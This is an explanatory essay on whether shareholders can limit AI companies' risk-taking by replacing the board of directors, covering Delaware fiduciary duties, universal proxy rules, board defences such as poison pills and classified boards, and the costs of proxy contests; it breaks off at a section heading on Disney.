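# Replacing the board of directors as investors' lever over AI risk

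## Shareholders, directors and managers: the chain of control

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors to run the company or to oversee those who run it. The board appoints the chief executive, who forms the company's management together with the other senior executives. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), management decides which models to train, when to release them and how much to spend on safety. AI risk here means harm from the company's AI systems. Investors who think management handles this risk badly can, in principle, elect other directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive.

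Replacing the board is an indirect remedy because company law gives shareholders a say in who governs the company but very little say in what those people then do. Many of the American rules come from Delaware, a leading state for incorporation, where Meta and other companies are incorporated.

### From a shareholder's vote to a model's release

The chain of control starts with shareholders, who elect the directors. Directors serve one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* sets out, unless the company has a classified board, where only some of the directors come up for election each year. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a single director or the whole board, sometimes without waiting for the annual meeting. They can do this with or without cause, though on a classified board they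 normally need a cause.

The second link runs from the board to the executives. The board chooses the chief executive, and shareholders have no vote on the choice. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware company law, lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's business decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy.

The third link runs from the executives to the AI systems. The statute leaves officers' duties to each company's bylaws and board resolutions, so the evidence for this link has to come from practice. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a survey of who can influence companies' conduct on AI, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) describe how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, reviewing the social effects of each release before deciding on the next. They infer, rather than document,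 that management took part in the review, because the GPT-2 team included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Management's role is clearer at Google. In 2018 its management withdrew the company from Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, after more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. Shareholders have no part in this account. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also note that researchers in corporate laboratories often have considerable autonomy, so a chief executive's control over the work is imperfect.

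Shareholders cannot bypass the board and give management orders. Only the board has the authority to manage the business, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, which rejects the popular idea that shareholders own and run it. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls the board's authority a cardinal precept of Delaware law. A fund with a tenth of the shares has no more right to demand that a company postpone a model than someone who owns none.

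Shareholders usually make requests of the board through a shareholder proposal, a resolution they put on the company's ballot that generally does not bind the board. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe two such proposals at Amazon. One in 2019 asked the board to prohibit sales of Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service, to government agencies, and one in 2020 asked for an independent study of the service's effect on civil rights. Amazon tried to block the vote, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, prevented it from doing so. Both proposals failed. Yet in 2020 Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police, shortly after IBM had done so and amid the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Management was free to do much of what a failed proposal had asked, just as it could have ignored one that passed.

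That leaves shareholders with few binding powers. In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, a Delaware judgment on a fight over board seats, Allen (1988) wrote that shareholders generally have two protections against a badly performing business. They can sell their stock or vote to replace the directors. Selling influences management only through the share price, and only if enough shareholders sell. Velasco, writing in a law review, accepts that shareholders' rights should stay limited to roughly voting and selling, but complains that other laws impede even these.

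Some companies have also signed agreements that give a particular shareholder a say over the board's decisions. Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, found such an agreement in conflict with the statute in the *Moelis* case, but the legislature then overrode the decision, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) reports. An investor with enough bargaining power can therefore negotiate for more than a vote. Someone who buys shares on the stock exchange cannot, so electing directors remains that investor's main binding power.

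### Owners and their agents

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) examined the 200 largest American corporations and concluded that the ownership of industrial wealth was increasingly separate from control over it. In 1932, he and Adolf Berle called this separation a hallmark of the large American company. Later research has qualified this view, because some large companies, including several AI companies, do have owners who control them. Even so, the historical survey *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* concludes that the separation is still the right reference point for American corporate governance.

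The standard account of why the separation matters is the principal-agent problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service for them and delegate some decisions to that agent. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on watching and steering the agent (monitoring), and the agent can spend money on giving guarantees of good conduct (bonding). Neither closes the gap entirely. Jensen and Meckling call the value that principals still lose through the agent's divergent decisions the residual loss, and they define the total as a sum:

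agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

The third term, the loss that remains after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worthwhile, matters most for what follows. Shareholders who tolerate some disobedience may have calculated that stopping it would cost more than it saves. Replacing the board is the most drastic form of monitoring, and the more expensive it is, the more disobedience it makes financial sense for shareholders to tolerate.

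The chief executive of an AI company might rush out a model to be first, against the wishes of shareholders who fear lawsuits, or hold back a profitable model that seems dangerous, against the wishes of shareholders who want the revenue. Under Jensen and Meckling's definition, either decision imposes an agency cost. In a listed company the problem arises at two levels, because directors are agents of the shareholders and executives answer to the directors.

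### What directors owe, and how far courts check them

Shareholders cannot command directors, but the law obliges directors to work for them. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two fiduciary duties, which are duties to look after another's interests and put them first. According to the State of Delaware, the duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests rather than their own. It also forbids them to break the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to have policies for complying with regulation and to monitor whether senior management follows them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them.

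Courts defer to directors when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out to have been unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board made it with due care and in good faith. A breach of the duty of care usually requires gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from the conduct expected of a careful fiduciary. A company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for such a breach, but never for disloyalty.

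Suppose a company's safety testers ask for three more months with a new model. The directors read the testers' report, question management, and approve the release anyway. The model then fails, and the company loses a lot of money. Shareholders who sue over the decision will most likely lose, because the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. The directors would have been equally protected if they had granted the three months and lost the market to a rival. A lawsuit is more likely to succeed if the directors had a personal stake in the decision or made no honest effort to see that the company obeyed the law.

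Courts are much less patient when directors tamper with an election, as the Blasius case showed. Blasius, an investment company with 9.1% of the mining company Atlas, wanted Atlas to sell assets, borrow heavily and pay the proceeds out to shareholders. In December 1987 it asked the other shareholders to pass a non-binding recommendation for this restructuring. It also asked them to enlarge the board from seven seats to fifteen and fill the eight new seats with its candidates, who would then have been a majority. Atlas's directors met by telephone the next day and added two members of their own choice. Because the charter capped the board at fifteen, Blasius could now win at most six seats.

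Allen accepted that the directors had acted in good faith and reasonably feared that the plan would do the company great harm, but he struck down the two appointments. He reasoned that directors may well know better than shareholders what is good for the company, but that this is irrelevant to who should sit on the board. Under his ruling, a board with a compelling enough justification might still interfere with a vote. Blasius very narrowly lost the vote. Judges will protect shareholders' chance to replace a board far more readily than they will correct the board's decisions, which makes the practical difficulty of replacing one more important.

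### The claim of Cihon, Schuett and Baum

Cihon, Schuett and Baum apply this reasoning to AI. They write that investors have extensive power over a corporation in principle, because shareholders whom management ignores can replace the board with people who will listen. In practice such efforts are "expensive and rare", which leaves management "substantial latitude". They name four other levers: voicing concerns to management, voting on shareholder proposals, selling the shares and suing the company.

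The claim is plausible, but the paper gives it only a few sentences. It cites a general introduction to corporate governance to show that contests are expensive and rare, and adds one count of activist investors' campaigns and the board seats won in 2019. It does not estimate what a contest costs or measure how much latitude management has. It also concedes that management often does respond to what investors want, particularly when the share price is at stake.

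Contested board elections could be rare even if investors' power to replace directors is strong, because directors who expect to lose may give way before anyone calls a vote. They could also be rare because they cost too much. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a contest costs, who would vote for the challenger, and whether management changes course when someone threatens a contest. The answers may differ between companies and almost certainly differ between kinds of harm.

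### Two kinds of AI risk

Some AI failures cost the company money, while others hurt people who own none of its shares. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, describes two uses of the same image-recognition model. A retailer uses it to process returned goods and loses money when fraudsters exploit the model's weaknesses. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and it harms patients with darker skin because it is less accurate for them. The retailer's shareholders bear its loss directly, but the hospital's owners lose money only to the extent that patients sue, regulators impose fines or the public stays away. A model that helped strangers build a weapon would be a more extreme case of harm to outsiders, since the victims could be anywhere and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

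An externality is an effect that does not show up in the cost of the activity causing it, such as pollution from a factory that saves money by polluting. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) had to decide whether directors must take externalities into account. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of Meta's public investors hold shares across the whole market, so harm that Meta does to the wider economy also hurts them through their other holdings. He argued that directors' duties to stockholders therefore require them to avoid that harm to diversified investors. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation, and that a company that wants a different rule can write it into its charter.

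Suppose a safety measure costs a company $100 million, saves it $30 million in expected losses, and saves outsiders $500 million. Society gains $430 million, but the company loses $70 million, and so do shareholders who own nothing else. If those shareholders controlled the board perfectly, they would tell it to refuse the measure. A chief executive who adopted it anyway would add to the residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sum, which leaves out the $500 million. If a liability law made the company pay for a fifth of the outside harm, the measure would save the company $130 million, and the same shareholders would want it out of self-interest.

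In theory, then, investors would have some control over the first kind of risk, where their financial interests, the directors' duties and the share price align. They would have much less control over the second kind, even if replacing a board became cheap and easy, because the shareholders who vote may not want what the people at risk want. Diversified investors may be the exception. The ruling on Meta limits what they can demand in court but leaves them free to vote for whichever directors they like.

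Companies' disclosures fit this division only loosely. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, a harm that can readily end in a lawsuit. Only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims at odds with those of people. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics (a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety), which experts in a companion study ranked among the most severe risks. Weapons and cyberattacks fit the pattern less well. The experts ranked them just as high, but they were among the risks that companies acknowledged most often, perhaps because cyberattacks hit companies too. Disclosure is also a poor measure of what a company does, and the sample omits several leading AI developers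 because they have no listed shares.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard scholar of corporate governance, argues that the best hope for private governance of AI safety, if there is one, is to make safety profitable, and that catastrophic risks call for government action. Board Agenda summarised his argument in December 2023. He was writing just after OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was charged with benefiting humanity rather than investors, had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors, including Microsoft, had not elected the board, but they put pressure on it, and within about a week Altman was back and new directors were joining.

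A board may still consider the interests of outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog criticised the breadth of the Meta opinion for casting doubt on directors' freedom to reduce such harms when nobody can compel them to. The business judgment rule gives directors considerable room to do so, as long as they can connect the choice in good faith to the company's own long-term interest.

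## How a board is replaced, and how it can defend itself

An investor who wants different directors has to find candidates, nominate them months before the annual meeting and persuade other shareholders to vote for them. The campaign is called a proxy contest because few shareholders of a listed company attend its meeting and most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes as they direct. The shareholder who runs the campaign is the challenger. A challenger who wants control nominates candidates for a majority of the seats (a control slate), while one who only wants a voice on the board nominates candidates for a minority (a short slate).

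### From the nomination to the new board's first decisions

A hypothetical Delaware company has one vote per share and nine directors, all elected every year. (Some AI companies have supervoting shares, which can prevent other investors from replacing the board.) The company held its last annual meeting on 20 May 2026 and will hold the next on 20 May 2027. A fund thinks management releases AI models too hastily, and it wants five seats so that a new majority can replace the chief executive.

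The fund starts by nominating its candidates. Delaware's statute lets each company set its own deadline, and most listed companies do so in an advance notice bylaw, a provision in the company's internal rules. A typical bylaw allows nominations between 120 and 90 days before the anniversary of the last meeting, so the fund can nominate from 20 January to 19 February 2027. Its notice has to name the candidates and disclose its shareholding, its backers and any arrangements between them. If the fund turns against management in March after a disastrous release, it has missed the window and must normally wait for the 2028 meeting, and an AI company can release several models in that time.

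The fund also needs to know who the other shareholders are. The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* lets the fund demand the stock ledger and the list of shareholders, and go to the Court of Chancery if the company has not replied within five business days. The company would then have to prove that the fund's purpose was improper.

Evidence about AI risk is harder to get. Under the law's current text, from 2025, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect mostly formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received. To get other specific records, it must show a compelling need and offer clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. The fund would probably not see a safety team's warning that never reached the board.

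The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote the federal rules for the campaign itself in *Universal Proxy* (2021). The central provision, Rule 14a-19, has been in force since 2022. It requires the fund to name its candidates to the company at least 60 days before the anniversary of the last meeting, though the bylaw will usually have required this earlier. The company must name its own candidates at least 50 days before the anniversary. The fund must also file a definitive proxy statement, which presents its candidates and its case, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The 67% threshold prevents the fund from getting its candidates onto everyone's ballot and then approaching only a few friendly institutions.

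For the nine-seat company, the calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January to 19 February | The fund nominates its candidates under the company's bylaw |
| 21 March | Federal deadline for the fund to name its candidates |
| 31 March | Federal deadline for the company to name its candidates |
| 21 March to 10 May | Period in which the record date, which determines who can vote, must fall |
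| 25 April | The fund's proxy statement is due, or five days after the company files its own if that is later |
| 10 May | The company must have its list of voters ready |
| 20 May | Shareholders vote |

Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, candidates win by plurality. If nine seats are open, the nine candidates with the most votes win them, even if some have the support of less than half the shares. The meeting also needs a quorum, normally a majority of the shares entitled to vote, represented in person or by proxy. The company appoints inspectors to count the votes. If the two sides dispute the result, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds office.

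If all five of the fund's candidates win, they can carry any ordinary vote on which they agree, because under the Delaware Code's default rules a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. They can dismiss the chief executive and appoint another, following any procedure the bylaws set. They can also change the company's AI policy, for example by requiring board approval for every major release or by letting the safety team delay one.

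Directors whom a fund nominates don't have to do what it wants, however, because they owe their duties to the company, not the fund. In 2010, Air Products was trying to buy Airgas, another industrial gas company. That September, Airgas's shareholders elected three directors whom Air Products had nominated, but in December the three joined the rest of the board in rejecting Air Products' offer as too low.

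Directors who campaigned for slower releases might likewise read the company's confidential test results and decide the pace was reasonable. The ruling on Meta applies to them too, so they could not sacrifice the company's value to protect the fund's other investments.

If the fund won only three seats, the other six directors could outvote its candidates on everything, including who sits on the board's committees. But unlike shareholders, the three could examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job as directors. They could find the safety team's warning and make the rest of the board discuss it.

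### One ballot for both sides

Until 2022, shareholders who voted by proxy in a contested board election usually had to choose between the company's card, which listed its own candidates, and the challenger's. Neither side could list the other's candidates without their consent, which they rarely gave. Shareholders could not combine the two slates by sending in both cards, because the later card cancelled the earlier one. Those who attended the meeting could vote for any mix of candidates. Large institutions sometimes sent someone to do this, but small investors seldom could.

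Rule 14a-19 requires each side to send a universal proxy card, which lists all the candidates neutrally. Some commenters on the proposed rule wanted to reserve the card for challengers with a substantial, long-held stake. The SEC refused because shareholders who vote in person face no such condition. A challenger with very few shares can therefore use the card if it meets the notice and solicitation requirements.

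The card affects short slates and control slates differently. Suppose shareholders with 40% of the votes support all five of the fund's candidates, and shareholders with 35% support the company's full slate of nine. The remaining 25% think the board needs some new directors but trust only two of the fund's candidates. The fund's supporters give their other four votes to company directors the fund doesn't oppose. The 25% vote for the same four, three other company directors and the two fund candidates they trust.

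| Candidates | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four company directors acceptable to everyone | 100% | Elected |
| Two fund candidates | 65% | Elected |
| Three other company directors | 60% | Elected |
| Three other fund candidates | 40% | Not elected |
| Two remaining company directors | 35% | Not elected |

The fund gets two seats instead of the five it wanted. With separate cards, the undecided shareholders would have had to choose one card or the other. If they had used the fund's card, all five of its candidates would have had 65% and the fund would have won control. If they had used the company's card, the fund would have won no seats.

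The universal card therefore makes it easier to replace one or two weak directors, because a challenger with a short slate can focus on the least convincing ones and ask shareholders to compare them with better candidates. A challenger with a control slate needs shareholders to elect nearly all its candidates, and the card makes it easier for them to elect only some. The SEC thought there might be more split results in which the challenger does not win a majority, but was unsure whether contests would become more frequent.

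Opponents of the rule warned that letting shareholders pick candidates individually could divide boards into factions and leave them without the right mix of skills. For example, shareholders of an AI company could blame a failure on the one director who understands its safety tests and vote her out. The SEC was not persuaded, and pointed out that both sides can still raise such concerns during the campaign. That seems a fair answer for large institutions, which have staff to study the candidates, but it is less convincing for small investors, who may know little more than the candidates' names.

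### Withholding votes from unopposed directors

Shareholders can also protest without nominating candidates. In a withhold campaign, an investor urges other shareholders not to vote for one or more of the company's nominees, such as the chair of the committee that oversees AI risk. This avoids most of the cost of a contest. If the investor does not ask anyone for a proxy, it can also avoid the universal proxy card and the duty to solicit holders of 67% of the votes.

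A withhold campaign cannot put anyone on the board. Under plurality voting, an unopposed director needs only one vote to win. Many large companies have switched to majority voting, under which a director needs more votes for than against. Even then, a director who fails to win re-election stays in office until a successor arrives or the director resigns. Delaware law lets directors sign an irrevocable resignation in advance that takes effect if they miss the required vote. The remaining directors can then usually fill the empty seat. The board cannot repeal a majority voting bylaw that shareholders adopted.

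Such a campaign works mainly through embarrassment, which can be effective. In 2004, Disney shareholders withheld more than 40% of the votes from Michael Eisner, who was both chair and chief executive. He kept his seat and remained chief executive, but the board made another director chair the same day.

Regulators are making these protests harder to publicise. If an investor with more than $5 million of a company's securities sends other shareholders written campaign material without asking for their proxies, the investor generally has to file it with the SEC as a Notice of Exempt Solicitation. Smaller investors used to file these notices voluntarily, as a free way to reach a wide audience. SEC staff began objecting to the voluntary filings in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Updates Proxy Rules and Schedules C&DIs* (2026). About 80% of the notices in 2025 appeared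 to be voluntary, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Modernizing Proxy Solicitation Rules*.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the notices. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Modernize The Proxy Solicitation Rules*, this could seriously affect environmental and social campaigns. A small shareholder with a complaint about AI safety would likewise have to rely on press releases, websites and direct contact.

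The same day, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their own proxy materials. Whether a company had to include proposals like those on facial recognition at Amazon would then depend on state law and the company's charter and bylaws. A shareholder could still pay to circulate a proposal independently, but *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also proposes to give companies more freedom to vote on such a proposal with the proxies they hold, unless individual shareholders opt out. The comment period runs until 20 November 2026, and the old rules apply in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Rule 14a-8 And Proxy Proposals* (2026). The SEC did not announce any change to Rule 14a-19. If the proposals are adopted, investors will find it harder to make requests of a board,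 but the formal procedure for replacing it will stay much the same.

### How courts judge a board's defences

Directors facing a contest can resist in many ways, most of them formally legal, but Delaware's judges also ask whether the directors used their powers fairly. This principle comes from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). Chris-Craft's management knew that some shareholders were preparing a contest, so it brought the annual meeting forward by about five weeks and moved it to a small town in upstate New York. The statute and the bylaws allowed both steps, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date, reasoning that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible."

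Courts developed two other tests in the 1980s. *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) required directors defending against a takeover to show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate. The *Blasius* ruling of 1988 was stricter, and required a compelling justification from directors whose main purpose was to interfere with a shareholder vote. A board's chances in court could therefore depend on which test the judge chose.

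The Delaware Supreme Court combined these tests in *Coster v. UIP Companies* (2023). Two shareholders each owned half of UIP, a property company, and could not agree on which directors to elect. One of them, Marion Coster, asked the court to appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The board then sold new shares to a long-serving employee, which cut her holding from a half to a third and ended the deadlock. The court let the sale stand because a custodian could have seriously damaged the business and the board also had good reasons to give this employee a stake.

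Under the combined test, a judge first asks whether the board faced a real threat to an important company interest and acted from proper motives, rather than to keep its seats. The judge then asks whether the board's response was reasonable in relation to the threat and left shareholders a genuine, uncoerced choice.

The court also kept Allen's point that directors' better judgement does not justify interfering with a vote. This applies to reckless and cautious boards alike, so a board cannot block a contest because it thinks the challenger would slow the company down or abandon safety testing, even if it is right.

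Recent legislation has left these rules in place. Delaware's March 2025 amendments were controversial because they created safe harbours for directors, officers and controlling shareholders in certain transactions where they have a personal interest, as Linklaters' *Delaware Enacts Additional 2025 Delaware Corporate Law and Alternative Entity Statute Amendments* (2025) reports. The amendments make some lawsuits harder to win but do not change how shareholders elect a board. The governor signed the next amendments, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), on 10 June 2026. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), the bill changes three sections of the statute, none of which governs board elections.

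### Classified boards

A classified board is the simplest defence, because it makes a challenger wait. Delaware allows up to three classes of directors. Shareholders can normally remove one of these directors early only for cause, which means serious misconduct or something close to it. A disagreement about how fast to release AI models would hardly qualify.

If the nine-seat company had three classes of three directors, only three seats would come up on 20 May 2027, and the fund needs five for a majority. Even if it won all three, the remaining six directors could keep the chief executive in place and carry on as before. The fund would have to return for the next annual meeting, say on 18 May 2028, and win at least two of the three seats up for election. With annual elections for every seat, it could have won its majority at the 2027 meeting. The three classes add a year, a second campaign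 and the risk that shareholders lose interest in between. If the fund missed the nomination window in early 2027, it could not take control before 2029.

The delay also protects boards that are more careful than their shareholders want. Directors who hold back a profitable model have at least two annual meetings to show they were right.

Courts enforce the waiting period quite strictly. At the Airgas meeting in September 2010, shareholders also approved a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, which would have let Air Products try to win a second class of seats after only four months. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the bylaw because it cut short directors' three-year terms.

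On the other hand, a board cannot divide itself into classes when a challenger appears. The classes have to be in the charter, in the company's first bylaws or in a bylaw that shareholders approved. A company with annual elections cannot borrow the protection either. In 2015 the directors of VAALCO, an energy company, declared that an attempt to remove them would be void because the company's charter and bylaws allowed removal only for cause. As Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) recounts, Laster ruled that shareholders can remove directors without cause unless the board is classified or the company has cumulative voting. (Cumulative voting lets shareholders pile all their votes onto one candidate.)

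### Poison pills

A poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, limits how many shares a challenger can buy. If anyone goes above a set threshold without the board's approval, the other shareholders can buy new shares at a steep discount.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a challenger goes above the threshold by buying 20 million. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $25 for every share they own. If they all do, the company has 180 million shares and $2 billion in new cash. The challenger's stake falls from 20% to about 11%. Each share is now worth about $39, so the challenger has lost roughly $220 million, which is why hardly anyone crosses the threshold on purpose.

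In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a board could adopt a pill without asking shareholders, but warned that the directors would have to justify keeping it if a real bid arrived. The court thought the pill would do little to hinder proxy contests, since a challenger could stay below the threshold and ask other shareholders for their votes.

A poison pill with a low threshold leaves a challenger with fewer votes of its own and a smaller share of any gain. In 2014 the Court of Chancery allowed the auction house Sotheby's to keep a pill that capped activist investors' stakes at 10% but let passive investors hold up to 20%. The activist fund Third Point had complained that this gave the board an unfair advantage in their contest for board seats. Sotheby's nevertheless gave Third Point three seats in a settlement within days of the ruling.

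Many pills also treat shareholders who act together as a single holder, so several pension funds with 2% each might cross a threshold simply by agreeing on a common plan on AI risk. In 2020 Williams, a pipeline company, adopted an extreme version, with a 5% threshold and a broad definition of acting together. The Court of Chancery struck the pill down in 2021, partly because it could deter shareholders from even talking to one another, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. Boards therefore have much less freedom to stop shareholders from discussing their concerns than to discourage them from building large stakes.

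A challenger who wins a majority of seats can have the new board cancel the pill, so pills work best alongside a classified board. Air Products needed control of Airgas's board to buy the company, and it would have had to win a second election to get it. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its pill, and Air Products gave up.

### Advance notice bylaws

Advance notice bylaws are meant to give the company time to examine candidates and shareholders time to compare them. But a board can also write one so demanding that almost any challenger makes a mistake, and then reject the nomination because of it. For example, a bylaw might require a challenger to describe every understanding between itself, its candidates, their relatives and anyone who has ever supported them, so that even an honest challenger could not be sure it had complied.

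*Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2024) is one such case. AIM, a small drug company, had already rejected one attempt to nominate directors, and in 2023 it tightened its bylaws as it faced another. When the shareholder Ted Kellner nominated candidates, the board rejected his notice.

The Delaware Supreme Court considered separately whether AIM's bylaws were valid and whether they were enforceable. A bylaw is invalid if it conflicts with the law or the company's charter, or if nobody could comply with it. The court found one of AIM's provisions, more than a thousand words long, unintelligible and therefore invalid. Even a valid bylaw is unenforceable if the board adopted it for an improper purpose, which the court examines with the Coster test. The court held the other challenged amendments unenforceable because the board had adopted them to obstruct Kellner's contest. Kellner still did not get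 his candidates onto the ballot, because he had given misleading answers.

Boards benefit from writing their bylaws early, because a judge will look much more favorably on a clear rule adopted before any challenge than on one adopted shortly after a challenger appears. Challengers must fully disclose their alliances. This is awkward for a coalition on AI safety, which might include funds, charities and former employees with informal, undocumented ties.

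### Limits on special meetings and written consent

In principle, shareholders could remove the directors before the annual meeting by calling a special meeting, or without any meeting by collecting signed consents from enough shareholders. One of these would be the obvious choice for a fund worried about a model due for release in the autumn.

Many companies have blocked shareholders from acting between annual meetings. Under the statute, only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws give someone else that right. Some companies give it to shareholders who together hold a certain percentage of the stock, and others don't give it to shareholders. But shareholders can act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter takes that right away. A board that later wants to remove the right needs shareholders to approve a charter amendment.

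Where written consent is available, using it takes more votes than winning at an annual meeting. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and holders of 80 million usually vote. In a two-way race for a seat at the meeting, a little over 40 million votes would win. Removing a director by written consent takes more than 50 million, because the law requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote. That is over 62% of the shares usually voted. The challenger also has only 60 days after the first consent is delivered to collect the rest.

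The challenger then has to fill the seats. If shareholders removed five of the nine directors without electing replacements, the remaining four could normally choose the successors. But under the Delaware Code, when the remaining directors are less than a majority of the board, holders of 10% of the voting shares can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. If the challenger wants its consents to replace the annual meeting, it has to empty and fill every seat, unless its support is unanimous.

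The board cannot avoid an annual meeting by refusing to hold one. Once the meeting is 30 days overdue, any shareholder can ask the court to order one. If the company never set a date, a shareholder can ask once 13 months have passed since the last meeting or election. At a court-ordered meeting, whatever shares are represented count as a quorum, so the board's supporters cannot block the election by staying away.

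### Changing the number of seats

A board can also add seats, which raises the number a challenger has to win for a majority. Most companies set the number of directors in their bylaws, which the board can often amend, and the sitting directors can usually fill any new seats. If the nine-seat company expanded its board to thirteen after the nomination window had closed, the fund's five candidates could no longer form a majority, even if they all won.

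Atlas tried something similar when it added two directors to keep Blasius from a majority, and the court undid it. Boards have more freedom to add seats when doing so does not decide who controls the company. In 2010 Airgas's shareholders voted its chief executive, Peter McCausland, off the board. The board promptly created a tenth seat and gave it to him, and he remained chief executive. Voting an executive off the board does not dismiss him from his job, which is why winning a majority of seats matters so much.

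Shrinking the board can serve the same purpose, since it leaves fewer seats to win. In *Vejseli v. Duffy* (2025), the Court of Chancery set aside the bitcoin mining company Ionic Digital's decision to cut the seats up for election from two to one while a contest was looming. A company also cannot remove a director by abolishing the seat. According to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, only shareholders can remove a director, and in 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board, because it conflicted with that rule. If the fund wins one seat, the other eight directors can outvote its candidate but cannot remove her.

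## What a proxy contest costs and who bears it

Even a board with none of these defences is expensive to challenge. The largest American contests now cost tens of millions of dollars. A fund that manages billions could pay that much if it expected to earn it back, but at a very large company it usually can't expect to, because it pays for the whole campaign and owns only a small fraction of the shares.

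### What the money buys

A challenger first needs lawyers to draft the nomination notice, write the proxy statement and go to court if the board rejects the candidates. Keith Gottfried, a governance adviser, calls the notice "incredibly time-consuming and expensive" (quoted in Booth, 2025, *Counting the cost of a proxy fight*).

Both sides then hire proxy solicitors, firms that find shareholders and ask for their votes. According to Booth, who writes for the data firm Diligent Market Intelligence, solicitors' fees now exceed $600,000 for companies and are nearly $200,000 for challengers. Bankers, public relations firms and advertising add to the bill. Some campaigns also hire private investigators to check directors' backgrounds and stock surveillance firms to identify who is buying and selling shares.

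The challenger also has to find candidates. In a contest over AI risk, the candidates would need to understand safety evaluations, know how to oversee a large company, have no ties to its competitors, and be willing to risk losing in public. Probably few people meet all these requirements, and the good candidates have other commitments.

Staff time is harder to price. Corporate Board Member's *Activism's New Paradigm*, by advisers who have worked on more than 50 activist campaigns, warns that the chief executive, finance chief and directors must spend substantial time on a contest. It puts the cost of a full campaign at a medium-sized company at $4 million to $6 million. Advisers have an interest in making contests sound daunting, but the point about time is surely right, and the challenger's analysts are also busy for months.

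A challenger's largest financial commitment is normally the big block of shares it buys and holds throughout the campaign. This exposes it to losses that a prudent investor would limit by spreading the money over many companies. If a fund puts $5 billion into an AI company and a rival's new model causes the share price to fall 20%, the fund loses $1 billion, however good its board candidates are. *Investors' Perceptions of Activism Via Voting*, a set of slides by Brochet, Ferri and Miller for a 2019 conference, calls activism that depends on buying a large stake "prohibitively costly in large firms".

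### Gantchev's estimate

Challengers keep much of their spending private, so researchers have to estimate it. *The costs of shareholder activism* (Gantchev, 2013) models a campaign as a series of decisions. The investor first negotiates its demands with management, then seeks seats on the board, and finally runs a proxy contest. It can give up at any stage, and it should continue only if it expects the next stage to be worth the cost. Researchers can therefore use activists' decisions to continue or stop to estimate what each stage costs them.

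A campaign that ended in a proxy contest cost $10.71 million on average. Campaign costs consumed more than two-thirds of activists' returns, leaving an average net return close to zero. The most successful quarter of activists earned more on the companies they targeted than on their other investments.

The exact cost is uncertain. Burkart and Lee's *Activism and Takeovers* cites Gantchev's estimate of $10.5 million, based on 1,492 campaigns from 2000 to 2007, but puts this at only about a third of the average gross return. Cetemen's *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism* (2026) cites a much lower estimate by Albuquerque, Fos and Schroth of $2.43 million per intervention. The estimates may differ partly because Gantchev's is the total for a campaign that went through all three stages.

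If the average activist barely breaks even, contests will mainly attract specialists who are better than average at them. Booth attributes many of the key contests since 2021 to Trian, Icahn, Elliott, Mantle Ridge and Ancora, none of which specialises in AI risk.

### Spending at Disney and in later contests

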